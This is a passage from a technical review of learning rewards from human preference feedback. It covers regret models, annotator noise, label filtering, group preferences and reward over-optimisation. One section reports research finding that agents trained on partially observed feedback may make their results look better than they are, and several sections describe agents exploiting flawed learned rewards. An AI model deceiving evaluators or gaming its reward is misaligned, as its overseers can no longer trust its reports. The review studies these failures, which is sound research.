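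Another remedy keeps the ending but lets clips run past it. After reaching the goal, the agent stays there and receives a reward of 0 at every further step. The designer fixes this 0 in advance, so the constant no longer cancels. Compare a clip that contains the last step to the goal and one step afterwards with a clip of two ordinary steps:

| Reward per ordinary step | Clip that passes the goal | Ordinary clip | Chance of preferring the clip that passes the goal |
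|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 73% |
| +1 | +1 | +2 | 27% |

Answers to this comparison show whether steps have negative or positive reward. In grid worlds that end at a goal, Knox and colleagues found that the partial return model performed catastrophically without such a remedy, with both human and simulated answers.

### The discount factor and the size of gains

A second gap appears when clips have only one step, as in most language model training, where annotators compare single replies. The partial return of such a clip is just its immediate reward, so γ has no effect on the answers. But γ can determine the best policy, as in Shah and colleagues' example of choosing between an immediate reward of 10 and a reward of 4 followed by one of 10. One-step comparisons can reveal the 4 and the 10, but they provide no information about γ. Unless the designer already knows γ, the choice of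 its value is arbitrary.

The third gap is the size of rewards, which feedback leaves undetermined when an annotator always chooses the clip with the higher partial return. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth +0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the agent should decline. In both cases, an annotator comparing clips of the three outcomes would rank the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last.

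This can also happen without any randomness. Suppose an agent can end a task at once for a reward of −10 or by taking two ordinary steps. If each ordinary step gives −4, taking the two steps is better, since they total −8. If each gives −6, quitting at once is better. An annotator who compares single steps prefers an ordinary step to quitting in both cases. Longer clips would solve this problem, but Knox and colleagues show how to construct a similar task for any fixed clip length.

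An annotator who sometimes makes mistakes gives more information about the reward than one who never does. Under the logistic formula, the chance of choosing the worse clip depends on how much worse it is, so the size of the difference can be inferred from how often the annotator makes mistakes. Skalse and colleagues stress that this works only if people's errors follow the formula and the data is unlimited.

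In the gamble, telling a win of 11 from a win of 9 would take more data than any study could collect. An annotator who follows the formula will prefer the safe outcome to a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and to a win of 9 about once in 8,100. If the annotator were less sensitive, so that every amount in the formula was divided by ten, they would choose the wins 75% and 71% of the time, respectively. Telling these two rates apart would still take about a thousand answers to that one question.

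It would be simpler to ask the annotator to choose between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over complete runs. Skalse and colleagues prove that these choices determine the reward up to differences that do not affect which policies are optimal. The annotator then has to judge an action by everything that might have followed from it, which is close to what the regret model already assumes people do.

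### Why regret determines the optimal policies

Under the regret model, an annotator gives the same score to the gamble whether it wins or loses. If the prize is 11, the annotator ranks both outcomes above the safe action, because gambling was the right decision, and if the prize is 9, the annotator ranks both below it. The two tasks now produce different rankings, even from an annotator who never makes a mistake.

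Knox and colleagues prove that regret is identifiable in general. The argument goes like this:

1. The best-fitting reward function reproduces the annotator's preference probabilities for every pair of clips, so it also ranks all the clips in the same order.
2. Regret can't fall below zero, and it is zero exactly when every action in a clip is optimal. The clips at the top of the ranking are therefore the ones that contain only optimal actions.
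3. Every optimal action appears in at least one of these clips, since the agent can always carry on optimally afterwards. The top clips thus show which actions are optimal in each state.
4. The fitted reward function and the annotator's own have the same top clips, so they have the same optimal policies.

The proof assumes only that the annotator prefers the clip with lower regret more than half the time and is indifferent when the regrets are equal. It holds with or without noise and doesn't depend on the logistic formula.

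When the annotator prefers the step with less regret, adding a constant to every step's reward can change the preference. With γ at 0.9 and a reward of −1 per step, a step right from cell 3 has a regret of 0 and a step left has a regret of 1.71, so the annotator prefers the step right. At +1 per step, the best plan is to stay in the corridor forever, which is worth 10. Leaving from cell 3 earns 1, so the step right has a regret of 9, and the annotator prefers the step left. The regret of a single step also depends on the discount factor, so even one-step clips can reveal information about it.

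These premises are far from practice. Nobody can collect answers about every pair of clips, and the proof assumes that the annotator recognises optimal behaviour. It also assumes that the algorithm can calculate regret exactly for every candidate reward function, whereas the algorithm in the delivery van experiments could only approximate it. The theorem establishes that nothing in the regret model itself prevents feedback from identifying the best policy. The delivery studies are better evidence of how much an algorithm learns from a few hundred imperfect answers.

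### The same policy but a different reward

Even perfect answers about regret don't determine a unique reward function. In the corridor, suppose one reward function gives −1 for every step and another gives the optimal advantages, which are 0 for each step right, −2 for a step left from cell 2 or 3, and −1 for bumping into the wall in cell 1. Every clip has the same regret under both, so comparisons can't distinguish them, but the difference doesn't matter as long as the corridor stays the same.

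Suppose a wall replaces the exit next to cell 3 and a new exit opens next to cell 1. An agent that receives a reward of −1 per step now walks left. An agent rewarded with the old advantages keeps walking into the new wall, because a step right still earns 0 and every step left earns a negative reward. Its reward function encodes the old route, much as TAMER's predictions encoded the way through the locked door.

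Skalse and colleagues worked out what various kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward when data is unlimited and γ is known. Some of their results appear below, where "noisy" means that answers follow the logistic formula applied to the discounted sum of rewards.

| Data | What remains open about the reward |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
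| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and the rewards of steps the agent can never reach |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips | At least the scale, and in some tasks everything except the sign and order of the rewards |
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

Skalse and colleagues allow clips of different lengths, including a clip with no steps, which is why the first row seems to contradict the finding that a constant can't be detected. An annotator comparing a single step with the empty clip would choose the step 27% of the time if it earned −1 and 73% of the time if it earned +1. Human studies normally show clips of equal length, and it is unclear how an annotator would judge an empty one.

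The second row follows from the telescoping sum. Shaping changes the return of a complete run by −Φ(s₀), so if all starting states have the same potential, every complete run's return changes by the same amount. The return of a clip from the middle of a run changes by an amount that depends on the states where the clip starts and ends, so comparisons of such clips can reveal the potential.

Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the aim is to find an optimal policy for the same environment. The main exception is when comparisons are noiseless and the task involves chance, as with the gamble. In a new environment, there may be no guarantee that the learned reward leads to a good policy. Skalse and colleagues consider data that determines only each action's expected reward, averaged over the possible next states. If the probabilities of those states change, a reward function that fitted the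 old environment perfectly can give the affected actions any expected reward. This result requires that rewards can vary with the next state. Comparisons from several environments would narrow the set of possible reward functions.

### Mistaking advantages for rewards

Most algorithms assume that annotators compare partial returns. If annotators compare regret instead, the algorithm still fits a function whose sum over each clip explains their answers. That function estimates the optimal advantage, but the algorithm gives it to the agent as a reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox and colleagues studied how much damage this does.

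An exact estimate does none. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0, and no action has more. The agent can therefore never collect more than 0 in total, and it collects exactly 0 by always taking the best action. Every state has an optimal value of 0, and the Bellman equation becomes

Q(s, a) = A∗(s, a) + γ × 0 = A∗(s, a)

When advantages serve as the reward, the action with the highest advantage is the best choice at any γ, so it no longer matters that one-step comparisons don't determine γ. Using advantages this way is also potential-based shaping with each state's optimal value as its potential, which *Policy invariance under reward transformations* recommends because it leaves the agent little to learn. In tests on 100 grid worlds, Q-learning learned fastest from the exact advantages, more slowly from advantages fitted to 100,000 simulated comparisons, and slowest from the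 true reward. An agent could also skip Q-learning and take the action with the highest fitted advantage.

A fitted function is rarely exact, though, and comparisons of equally long clips leave its constant open. Say the algorithm learns the corridor's advantages correctly except that it adds c to each. A step right then earns c, and a step left from cell 3 earns c − 2, so a lap between cells 2 and 3 earns

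c + (c − 2) = 2c − 2

When c is greater than 1, this lap earns positive total reward, and so does bumping into the wall in cell 1. An agent that maximizes total reward without discounting will therefore never go to the goal. An agent that just takes the highest-scoring action in each cell would still go right, because adding c to every action in a cell doesn't change how the actions rank.

An error in the other direction makes the agent try to end the episode. For example, suppose a guard robot ought to patrol forever, and switching itself off has an advantage of −3. If the fitted function is 0.5 too low everywhere, each step of the patrol scores −0.5, while switching off scores −3.5 once. The patrol's total reaches −3.5 after seven steps and keeps falling, so the robot switches off immediately.

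Knox and colleagues therefore predicted that an agent that mistakenly treats the function as a reward will never end the task if the most rewarding loop has a positive total, and will always end it if even that loop has a negative total. When this tendency happens to suit the task, the agent should do at least as well as one that chooses the action with the highest fitted advantage. Otherwise, it should do no better.

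The test of this prediction consisted of 1,080 runs in 90 grid worlds of three to ten cells. In 60 of these worlds, the best policy ends the task, and in the other 30 it continues it forever. The algorithm learned from 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated comparisons of one-step or two-step clips, with and without noise. The two agents performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of them the difference went in the predicted direction. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

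The prediction seems to have come from an earlier analysis of the same 90 worlds, so the 73 runs confirm it less strongly than runs on new worlds would have. Its logic is sound for any task without chance or discounting, but the theory gives no way to know in advance whether a fitted function will contain a positive loop. The 1,005 runs with no difference suggest that the mistake is often harmless, which may help explain why algorithms built on partial return work as well as they do.

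Letting clips run past the end of the task also helps here. In 30 larger grid worlds, agents that used the fitted function as a reward performed poorly when the clips didn't include steps after the end. Including those steps moved the highest fitted value in each state closer to 0, and more training data moved it closer still. But it didn't reach 0 everywhere, and Knox and colleagues warn that the learned reward will still often lead agents to seek or avoid the end of the task for no good reason.

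A designer could force the highest value in each state to 0 by subtracting it from the value of every action in that state. In the 90 small worlds, this removed every difference between the two agents. Knox and colleagues advise against it because it is safe only if annotators compare regret. If they compare partial returns, a perfectly fitted function for the corridor gives −1 to every step. The subtraction turns these values into 0, so the agent no longer has any incentive to reach the goal.

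## Random errors and systematic bias in human feedback

Proofs about what feedback can determine assume an annotator who follows a known formula and gives unlimited answers. Real annotators press the wrong key, guess when two clips look alike, overlook things and disagree with one another. Researchers often call all of this noise, but these behaviors affect the learned reward in different ways.

| What happens | Example | Effect of collecting more answers |
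|---|---|---|
| Slip | The annotator means A and presses B | Slips average out |
| Near-tie | Two clips are about equally good, so the annotator guesses | The guesses average out, and an even split correctly indicates a small difference |
| Error that depends on the clips | A fast robot looks competent, so annotators overlook the mess it leaves | The error stays |
| Disagreement | One person wants speed and another wants quiet | The answers settle on a mixture of both aims |

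People also praise more than they criticise, and they change their standards as an agent improves. An algorithm that models each action's rating as fixed will treat those habits as noise too.

### Flipping one answer in ten

Suppose annotators follow the logistic formula, except that slips flip a share ε of their answers regardless of what the clips show. If they would choose clip A with probability P without slips, they now choose it with probability

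(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

When A's total reward is higher by 4, P is 98.2%, but with ε at 10%, annotators choose A only 88.6% of the time. An algorithm that ignores slips then infers a reward difference of ln(0.886 / 0.114), or about 2.05.

| True difference | Inferred with 10% flipped | With 30% flipped | With 50% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.63 | 0 |
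| 4 | 2.05 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 8 | 2.19 | 0.85 | 0 |

The order stays the same as long as ε is below 50%. At 50% the answers are unrelated to the clips, and above 50% the order reverses.

Random errors shrink large differences in learned reward more than small ones, which can lead an agent to choose wrongly even when it ranks the rewards correctly. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a 20% chance of 8. The gamble is worth 1.6 on average, so the agent should take it. If annotators compared each prize with getting nothing and 10% of their answers were flipped, the agent would value the sure reward at 0.78 and the gamble at 20% of 2.19, or 0.44, so it would take the sure reward instead.

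Slips also increase the number of answers needed. If a fraction ε of answers are slips, comparing two clips of nearly equal quality takes about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many answers. That is 1.6 times as many when ε is 10% and 25 times as many when it is 40%.

An algorithm that knows ε can solve the formula for P and recover the full difference of 4. Christiano and colleagues made this kind of correction by assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to flipping 5% of answers. If 10% of answers were actually flipped, an algorithm using their assumption would recover a difference of about 2.56.

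### Simulated annotators who make mistakes

This arithmetic describes the average over very many answers. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tested what errors do to algorithms that have only a limited number. They wrote a program that adds up the coded reward in each clip and then does the following:

1. It skips the pair if neither clip's total reaches a threshold.
2. It calls the clips equal if their totals are close enough.
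3. Otherwise, it chooses a clip using the logistic formula, after multiplying the totals by a constant β. A very large β means that it always prefers the higher total, and a β of 0 means that it chooses at random.
4. It flips the answer with probability ε.

The program can also be short-sighted, giving each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it, so the first step of a 50-step clip counts 0.6% as much as the last. This can reverse a preference. Suppose one 20-step clip earns 1 per step for its first 10 steps and nothing afterwards, while another earns nothing for 10 steps and then 0.6 per step. Their totals are 10 and 6, but the program scores them at 2.3 and 3.9, so it always prefers the worse clip.

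Lee and colleagues compared a perfect annotator with five others, each with one imperfection. They tested PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms performed well with annotators who skipped pairs or called them equal. On the four-legged robot, these annotators were even more useful than the perfect one, who had to pick a winner every time. But both algorithms often did badly when 10% of answers were flipped or when the annotator chose by the logistic formula with β = 1.

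The algorithms performed poorly with the logistic annotator even though they assume exactly the formula it uses. Its errors should average out with enough data, so the poor results suggest that the algorithms had too few answers or fitted individual errors too closely.

Some later methods are more robust. On the four-legged robot, Yang and colleagues flipped up to 20% of the answers. Their method's performance declined only gradually, and it still beat the alternatives at 20%.

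### Errors that follow a feature

Suppose a thorough cleaning robot deserves a reward 4 higher than a quick one. Annotators judge most clips correctly, but the quick robot looks busier, so 80% of their answers are reversed when they compare quick and thorough cleaning. They choose the thorough robot only 21% of the time (0.2 × 98.2% + 0.8 × 1.8%). The algorithm infers a reward difference of −1.32 instead of 4 and learns to prefer quick cleaning.

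If only one comparison in ten involves this choice and annotators make no other errors, 8% of all answers are flipped. When random slips flipped 10% of answers, the algorithm still inferred a positive difference of 2.05. The overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of the damage. Collecting more answers will only strengthen the algorithm's inference that quick cleaning is better.

Errors can depend on a feature of the clips without doing much harm. If annotators confuse only clips that look alike, and those clips have similar rewards, the mistakes affect only small differences in reward. The algorithm can learn the large differences from other pairs.

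### Filtering suspect labels

*RIME* (2024) tries to find wrong labels and repair them. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) describes the method as measuring how far each label departs from the current reward model's prediction. When a label states a definite preference, this measure equals the cross-entropy loss, so the label scores 0.02 if the model gives it a probability of 98% and 3.9 if the model gives it 2%. RIME treats labels with low scores as correct and flips those it classifies as wrong. The method performs well with up to 30% of labels flipped at random. Random errors have no pattern, so the predictions of a reward model that has learned the general trend will tend to contradict them.

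In the cleaning robot example, the errors form the main pattern in the labels. After fitting this pattern, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 79% and the right answer 21%, so wrong labels score 0.24 and correct labels score 1.56. A filter that flags labels with high scores would then be more likely to flag the correct ones.

Li and colleagues tested RIME on three simulated robots with labels from the coded reward, flipping 10% to 40% of them in various patterns. These are the average returns for the running robot HalfCheetah, out of a possible 1,000:

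| Which labels were wrong | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Pairs of similar clips | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Pairs that differ greatly in the force on the joints | 642 | 594 | 440 | 114 |
| Pairs on which the reward model was least certain | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Similar clips on which the model was also uncertain | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

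Across the three robots, patterned errors at a 10% rate led to a lower return than random errors at the same rate in 20 of 24 comparisons. But each result averages only five runs, which varied widely, and the effect differed between robots. On the two-legged Walker, errors on uncertain pairs reduced the return less than random errors did at every rate except 40%.

Li and colleagues treat a lower return as a sign that errors are harder to detect, but it could also mean that the errors RIME missed were more harmful. Errors that are harder to detect can do less harm. In one test, the researchers flipped the labels most likely to pass RIME's filter, and on Walker these errors did less damage than random ones at every error rate. A wrong label passes the filter easily when the model scores the clips nearly equally, and such a label may have little effect.

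They also compared RIME with three algorithms without a filter, including PEBBLE. RIME came first in 6% of the comparisons on HalfCheetah, 37% on Walker and 44% on the four-legged robot. If the four methods were equally good, each would come first 25% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah result counts clearly against filtering. SURF was often the worst method, and it may spread early mistakes because it uses its own learned reward to label additional clips.

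A program produced all these errors. Those that track the reward model's uncertainty are somewhat artificial because a person doesn't know where that uncertainty is high. Li and colleagues came closer to natural errors by asking vision-language models, which process both images and text, to compare pictures from two tasks. In cart pole, the smallest model gave the wrong answer 46% of the time, mostly when the pictures were similar. An agent trained on its answers still learned to keep the pole fairly upright, scoring −201, where 0 is best. With the same share of random errors, the agent scored −2,237.

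In a harder task, where a robot arm had to push a football into a goal, the models answered wrongly 30% to 46% of the time and no agent solved it. Many errors again involved similar pictures, but sometimes the goal hid most of the ball. Li and colleagues leave studying how often people make such errors to future work.

### How often people contradict a coded reward

Researchers usually estimate the error rate in human answers by counting how many contradict a coded reward. In Kompatscher and colleagues' study with a one-legged robot, 11% to 13% of answers did. Yang and colleagues found far higher rates in two existing datasets from Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated hand. People had compared clips of the hand manipulating a pen, and their answers contradicted the coded reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other. They conclude that these annotations are exceptionally noisy.

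Random errors alone are unlikely to explain disagreement rates above 50%. If the coded reward is the right standard, such errors push the rate towards 50% but not past it, except by chance in a small sample. Annotators may all have misjudged the hand's movements in the same way. The coded reward may also leave out something they cared about, such as whether the hand seemed in control of the pen. Or they may have judged where the pen was heading, while the disagreement count was based on the total reward within each clip. In that case, annotators could agree with the goal behind the coded reward and still contradict it.

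The trained agents' scores don't settle the question. Yang and colleagues' method scored 70 on one pen task and 89 on the other with these labels, although an agent that faithfully followed mostly wrong labels should have done badly. But algorithms that learn from recordings tend to stay close to the recorded behaviour, so they can do well even with a poor reward. Researchers call this the survival instinct, and Yang and colleagues chose different recordings for most of their tests to avoid it. For the pen tasks, their method also includes a term that encourages the agent to imitate the recordings.

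Human feedback that disagrees with the coded reward is not necessarily wrong. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, participants' ratings followed the coded reward only loosely, which the paper attributes to preferences that this reward misses. Agents trained on these ratings still performed almost as well as agents trained on simulated ratings.

However, its own analysis shows that random error could produce the same result. On average, its loss is lowest when each clip's predicted rank equals the average rating the clip would receive. The learned order is therefore correct as long as better clips have higher average ratings, even if many individual ratings are out of order. (The analysis ignores the way the method samples clips by their observed ratings.)

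The instructions probably helped as well, since they told participants to prefer slow, controlled movements to fast, unstable ones, and to value staying near the target over reaching it briefly. People could practise first and skip any clip they were unsure about. Together, the pen and rating results suggest that a contradiction rate measures how often people disagree with a coded reward, but not which of the two is wrong. Asking the same person the same question twice would help identify slips and guesses, because those vary between occasions, but it would not separate stable preferences from stable misperceptions.

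When there is no coded reward, researchers can measure how often annotators agree with each other. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) collects agreement rates from earlier studies: 73% to 77% for text summaries, 63% for the helpfulness and harmlessness of chatbot replies, and 60% for music. If every pair had a right answer and two people each got it wrong independently with probability ε, they would agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Agreement of 63% would then mean that each person is wrong about 24% of the time. For music especially, much of the disagreement may be a difference in taste.

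### A wrong model of human choice

An algorithm that learns rewards from choices needs a model of how people choose, and some mistakes in that model are harmless. If annotators are half as sensitive to reward differences as the algorithm assumes, the algorithm infers differences half their true size, and the same policies remain optimal.

Other mistakes can have large effects. When people nearly always prefer one clip, a tiny change in the probability of that choice greatly changes the inferred reward. Under the logistic formula, a choice that people make 99.9% of the time implies a reward difference of 6.9, while 99.99% implies 9.2. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that small errors in a model of human behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They construct their examples to be as bad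 as possible. Under further assumptions that they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so a better model of people guarantees a better reward estimate.

People's irrationality can even be informative when the algorithm accounts for it. Suppose a short-sighted person must choose between a coin now and a treasure worth 10 two steps later. They halve the value of a reward for each step of delay, so the treasure feels worth 2.5. They will take a coin worth 3 but not a coin worth 1. A far-sighted person would choose the treasure in both cases, so the algorithm could not infer from their choice whether the coin was worth 1 or 3.

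An algorithm that accounts for the short-sightedness can infer that a coin somebody takes is worth more than 2.5, whereas one that assumes far-sighted choice will conclude that it is worth more than 10. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found, in simulations of people acting in a task, that treating systematic biases as random noise sometimes gave worse results than ignoring the person's behaviour altogether. When the algorithm modelled the biases correctly, though, an irrational person's behaviour could reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational person's.

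Lee and colleagues suggest that algorithms could learn more efficiently by estimating how an annotator departs from rationality. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to train annotators to follow the algorithm's model.

### What the annotator cannot see

Even a perfectly rational annotator can give misleading answers about events outside the camera's view. Suppose one clip shows a household robot leaving a small stain, with a reward of −1, and the annotator knows that nothing happened out of view. In the second clip, the visible room is spotless, but the robot has broken a vase next door, with a reward of −10. The annotator knows that unseen rooms are usually fine, so they expect a reward of about −0.5 there. They compare −1 with −0.5 and prefer the second clip 62% of the time. With full information, they would almost never prefer it.

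Asking more annotators would not help, because they would all watch the same video. They might agree consistently, so measuring agreement would not reveal the problem either.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse annotators who judge each clip by what they believe happened. They prove conditions under which an agent trained on such feedback will make its results look better than they are, sacrifice some performance to make its good work more visible, or both. The first behaviour fits a concern that Kaufmann and colleagues mention in their survey, that agents may learn to exploit errors in human judgement.

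An algorithm can sometimes correct for this if it is given what annotators saw and what they believe about the rest. In the example, it would treat the answer as a comparison of a visible stain with an average unseen room. Lang and colleagues show that such a correction can sometimes recover the true return up to a constant. In other realistic cases, several different returns remain possible however much feedback is collected. Showing the annotator the other room would provide information that no correction can supply.

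### Groups with different aims

Suppose three delivery robots are fast, steady and slow. Of the annotators, 60% rank them fast, steady, slow, and the other 40% rank them steady, slow, fast. Nobody makes a mistake. If the algorithm sees equal numbers of answers about every pair, it gets these results:

| Robot | Wins against fast | Wins against steady | Wins against slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
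| Fast | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Steady | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Slow | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A single logistic reward model ranks the robots by their average win rate, so it gives the steady robot the highest reward, even though most people prefer the fast one, which wins 60% of the comparisons between the two. Without any clips of the slow robot, the fast one would have the higher reward, so the order of the fast and steady robots depends on whether the annotators also see the slow one.

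*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard preference learning follows the Borda count, a rule from voting theory, when the data omit something that affects the answers, such as the annotator's identity, instructions or mood. An annotator may also be able to gain influence by lying. If enough people in the larger group falsely claimed to prefer the slow robot to the steady one, the fast robot would rank first.

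One proposed method estimates a range of possible rewards for each option instead of a single number. A wide range indicates that hidden differences may be affecting the answers. A designer can then investigate or choose options that do reasonably well across the range, but the method doesn't determine whose preferences should count.

### Order, length and medium

The way researchers present a choice can also change the answer. Broukhim and colleagues asked 94 people to rate pairs of chatbot replies from 1 to 100, either as text or as computer-generated speech with the same words. Raters saw or heard the two replies one after the other and rated whichever came second slightly but significantly higher. They also gave longer replies higher ratings, an effect about 40% larger in text than in speech.

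The average ratings of the text group and the speech group favoured the same reply for only 53 of the 100 pairs, which is close to chance. Part of the disagreement arose because each average came from only about nine people, and the groups agreed more often on pairs with a clear winner. But the effect of the medium also varied significantly between prompts, so a designer who trains a speaking assistant on ratings of text may be using the wrong preferences.

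The simplest remedy for individual variation is to average. Broukhim and colleagues measured reliability as the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between replies. For a single person it was 0.24 with text and 0.31 with speech. If r is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of an average of k ratings is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With about nine ratings per reply, it rose to 0.74 for text and 0.81 for speech. Averaging cannot remove a bias that all annotators share, such as a preference for longer replies. Order effects are easier to handle because half the annotators can see the replies in the opposite order, so that the bias favours each reply equally often and behaves more like random error.

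### Correcting the loss

A filter has to decide whether each individual label is wrong. Corrected losses instead adjust the training so that the errors cancel on average. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, apply this idea to labels of "good" or "bad" on single chatbot replies. Let μ be the probability that a good reply receives the label "bad" and ν the probability that a bad reply receives the label "good". When the label is "good", the algorithm replaces the ordinary loss with

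[(1 − ν) × loss for "good" − μ × loss for "bad"] / (1 − μ − ν)

For the label "bad", it uses the same formula with the two losses swapped and μ and ν swapped.

Suppose both error rates are 10% and the reward model gives a reply an 80% chance of being good. The ordinary losses are 0.22 for the label "good" and 1.61 for "bad", and the corrected losses are 0.05 and 1.78. If the reply really is good, it receives the label "good" 90% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1.78 ≈ 0.22, the same as the ordinary loss with a perfect label. Without the correction, the average would be 0.36.

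The correction works for any error rates that add up to less than 1, but training becomes less stable as the rates rise. With both rates at 40%, the formula divides by 0.2, which amplifies the random variation between labels. The correction also requires the error rates as inputs. For the cleaning robot, correcting with a single overall rate of 8% would hardly change the result, because the errors are concentrated in one kind of comparison.

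Noisy labels alone generally don't reveal how the error rate varies, so CleanRM uses a small set of labels assumed to be correct, perhaps from expert checks. It works in three steps:

1. A neural network guesses μ and ν for each reply. Using these guesses, the method converts every noisy label (1 for good, 0 for bad) into (label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν). With 10% error rates, the result is 1.125 for "good" and −0.125 for "bad", which again averages to the correct value.
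2. The method matches the converted labels with the clean ones at the lowest total cost, where a match costs more if the replies or their labels differ. It adjusts the guesses to reduce this cost.
3. It trains the reward model with the corrected loss and the estimated rates.

Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on three datasets, keeping 5% of the training labels clean and corrupting the rest at rates that varied from reply to reply. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

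| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss with one overall error rate | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best of 20 alternative methods | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating separate error rates accounts for much of the improvement. But a program generated the errors, using another reward model's predictions to decide which labels were likely to flip. Human errors may be harder to predict from a reply's content. Pan and colleagues also leave pairwise comparisons, the usual form of feedback in robot studies, to future work.

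In an example of an uncertain label, one reply offers practical help and the other offers sympathy. The example assumes that the true preference is for practical help, so annotators who prefer sympathy add noise. But if those annotators actually want sympathy, the method will treat their preference as an error and remove it. The preferences of whoever labels the clean set become the standard for what counts as an error.

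### Separate rewards for separate groups

An algorithm that tracks who gave each answer can learn even from a trainer who is usually wrong, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*. This is sensible only if all the trainers want the same thing. A trainer who wanted the opposite of what the others wanted would give the same labels as one who is usually wrong, and the agent would learn to do what that trainer disliked.

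Fitting a separate reward function for each person avoids that problem, but few people give enough answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose a compromise called PREC, which sorts people into a small number of groups and learns one reward function per group. It alternates between two steps:

1. It assigns each person to the group whose reward function best predicts their labels.
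2. It refits each group's reward function mainly to its members' labels, with a small weight on everyone else's so that small groups don't overfit.

Suppose someone has labelled three clips. One group's reward function gives those labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, while another group's gives them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. The products are 0.504 and 0.12, so if both groups were equally likely beforehand, there is an 81% chance that the person belongs to the first. One mistaken label would not necessarily change the assignment, because the other labels count too. Random errors can then average out within each group without erasing the differences between groups.

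Kim and colleagues tested PREC with 30 simulated users who cared to different degrees about qualities such as a robot's stability and energy use. Each user labelled 50 or 100 clips as good or bad. With three or five groups and error-free labels, PREC satisfied both the average user and the least satisfied 30% better than a single shared reward function or a separate one for each user. This advantage largely persisted when the researchers changed 16% or 28% of the labels using Lee and colleagues' error types.

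The designer has to choose the number of groups, and a person whose preferences fit none of them still gets a policy trained for one of those groups. PREC can also group people by a shared misperception instead of a shared preference. If several people fail to notice the mess left by the quick cleaning robot, PREC may put them in their own group and train a robot for them that cleans quickly but leaves a mess.

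## What happens when a policy is optimised against a learned reward

Even if annotators made no mistakes and all wanted the same thing, their answers would cover only the behaviour they had seen. A learned reward also scores everything else an agent could do, and those scores are guesses. An agent that maximises the learned reward will seek out the highest scores, including guesses that are far too high. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how the learned reward then keeps rising while the true reward often improves only for a while and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

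### One wrong number

For example, suppose a robot is in a hallway of six cells, with its dock in cell 0 and a cupboard in cell 5. At each step it can rest or move one cell. Its owner wants it to wait at the dock, so the true reward is 1 for each step it rests there and 0 for anything else. The learned reward is correct except that it gives 2 for resting in the cupboard, and no clip showed the robot resting there.

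With γ at 0.9, resting at the dock forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Under the learned reward, resting in the cupboard forever is worth 20. Each step of travel multiplies these values by 0.9.

| Cell | 0 (dock) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (cupboard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal value, true reward | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.29 | 6.56 | 5.90 |
| Optimal value, learned reward | 11.81 | 13.12 | 14.58 | 16.2 | 18 | 20 |

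Through the Bellman equation, one overestimate raises the estimated value of every cell from which the robot can reach the cupboard. The robot now leaves its dock, and its true return from there drops from 10 to 0. With γ below about 0.87, the robot would stay at the dock, as would a TAMER agent, which uses γ = 0.

An underestimate would have been harmless here. If the learned reward for the cupboard had been −2, the robot would have avoided it and done its job.

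This problem barely affects average accuracy on the judged steps. Suppose one judged step in 1,000 had shown the robot resting in the cupboard, and the fitted reward for resting there was still 2. The average error over the judged steps would be only 0.002. After optimisation, the robot spends nearly all its time in the cupboard, so the average error on the steps it actually takes is close to 2.

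### Low training error without low regret

A policy's regret is the amount by which its expected return falls short of the best policy's. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that a fitted reward can become accurate on the kind of comparisons it was trained on while the resulting policy still has high regret. This can happen even when the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and annotators follow the logistic formula exactly. In their example with four actions, the expected regret of taking the action with the highest fitted reward is at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are.

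The problem comes from options that the data barely cover. Suppose annotators compare actions A and B 999 times, but compare action C only once, with B. If C would normally lose four times out of five, it still has a 20% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, the fitted reward for C rises as high as the method allows, and the agent chooses C, even though the fit still predicts the other 999 answers well.

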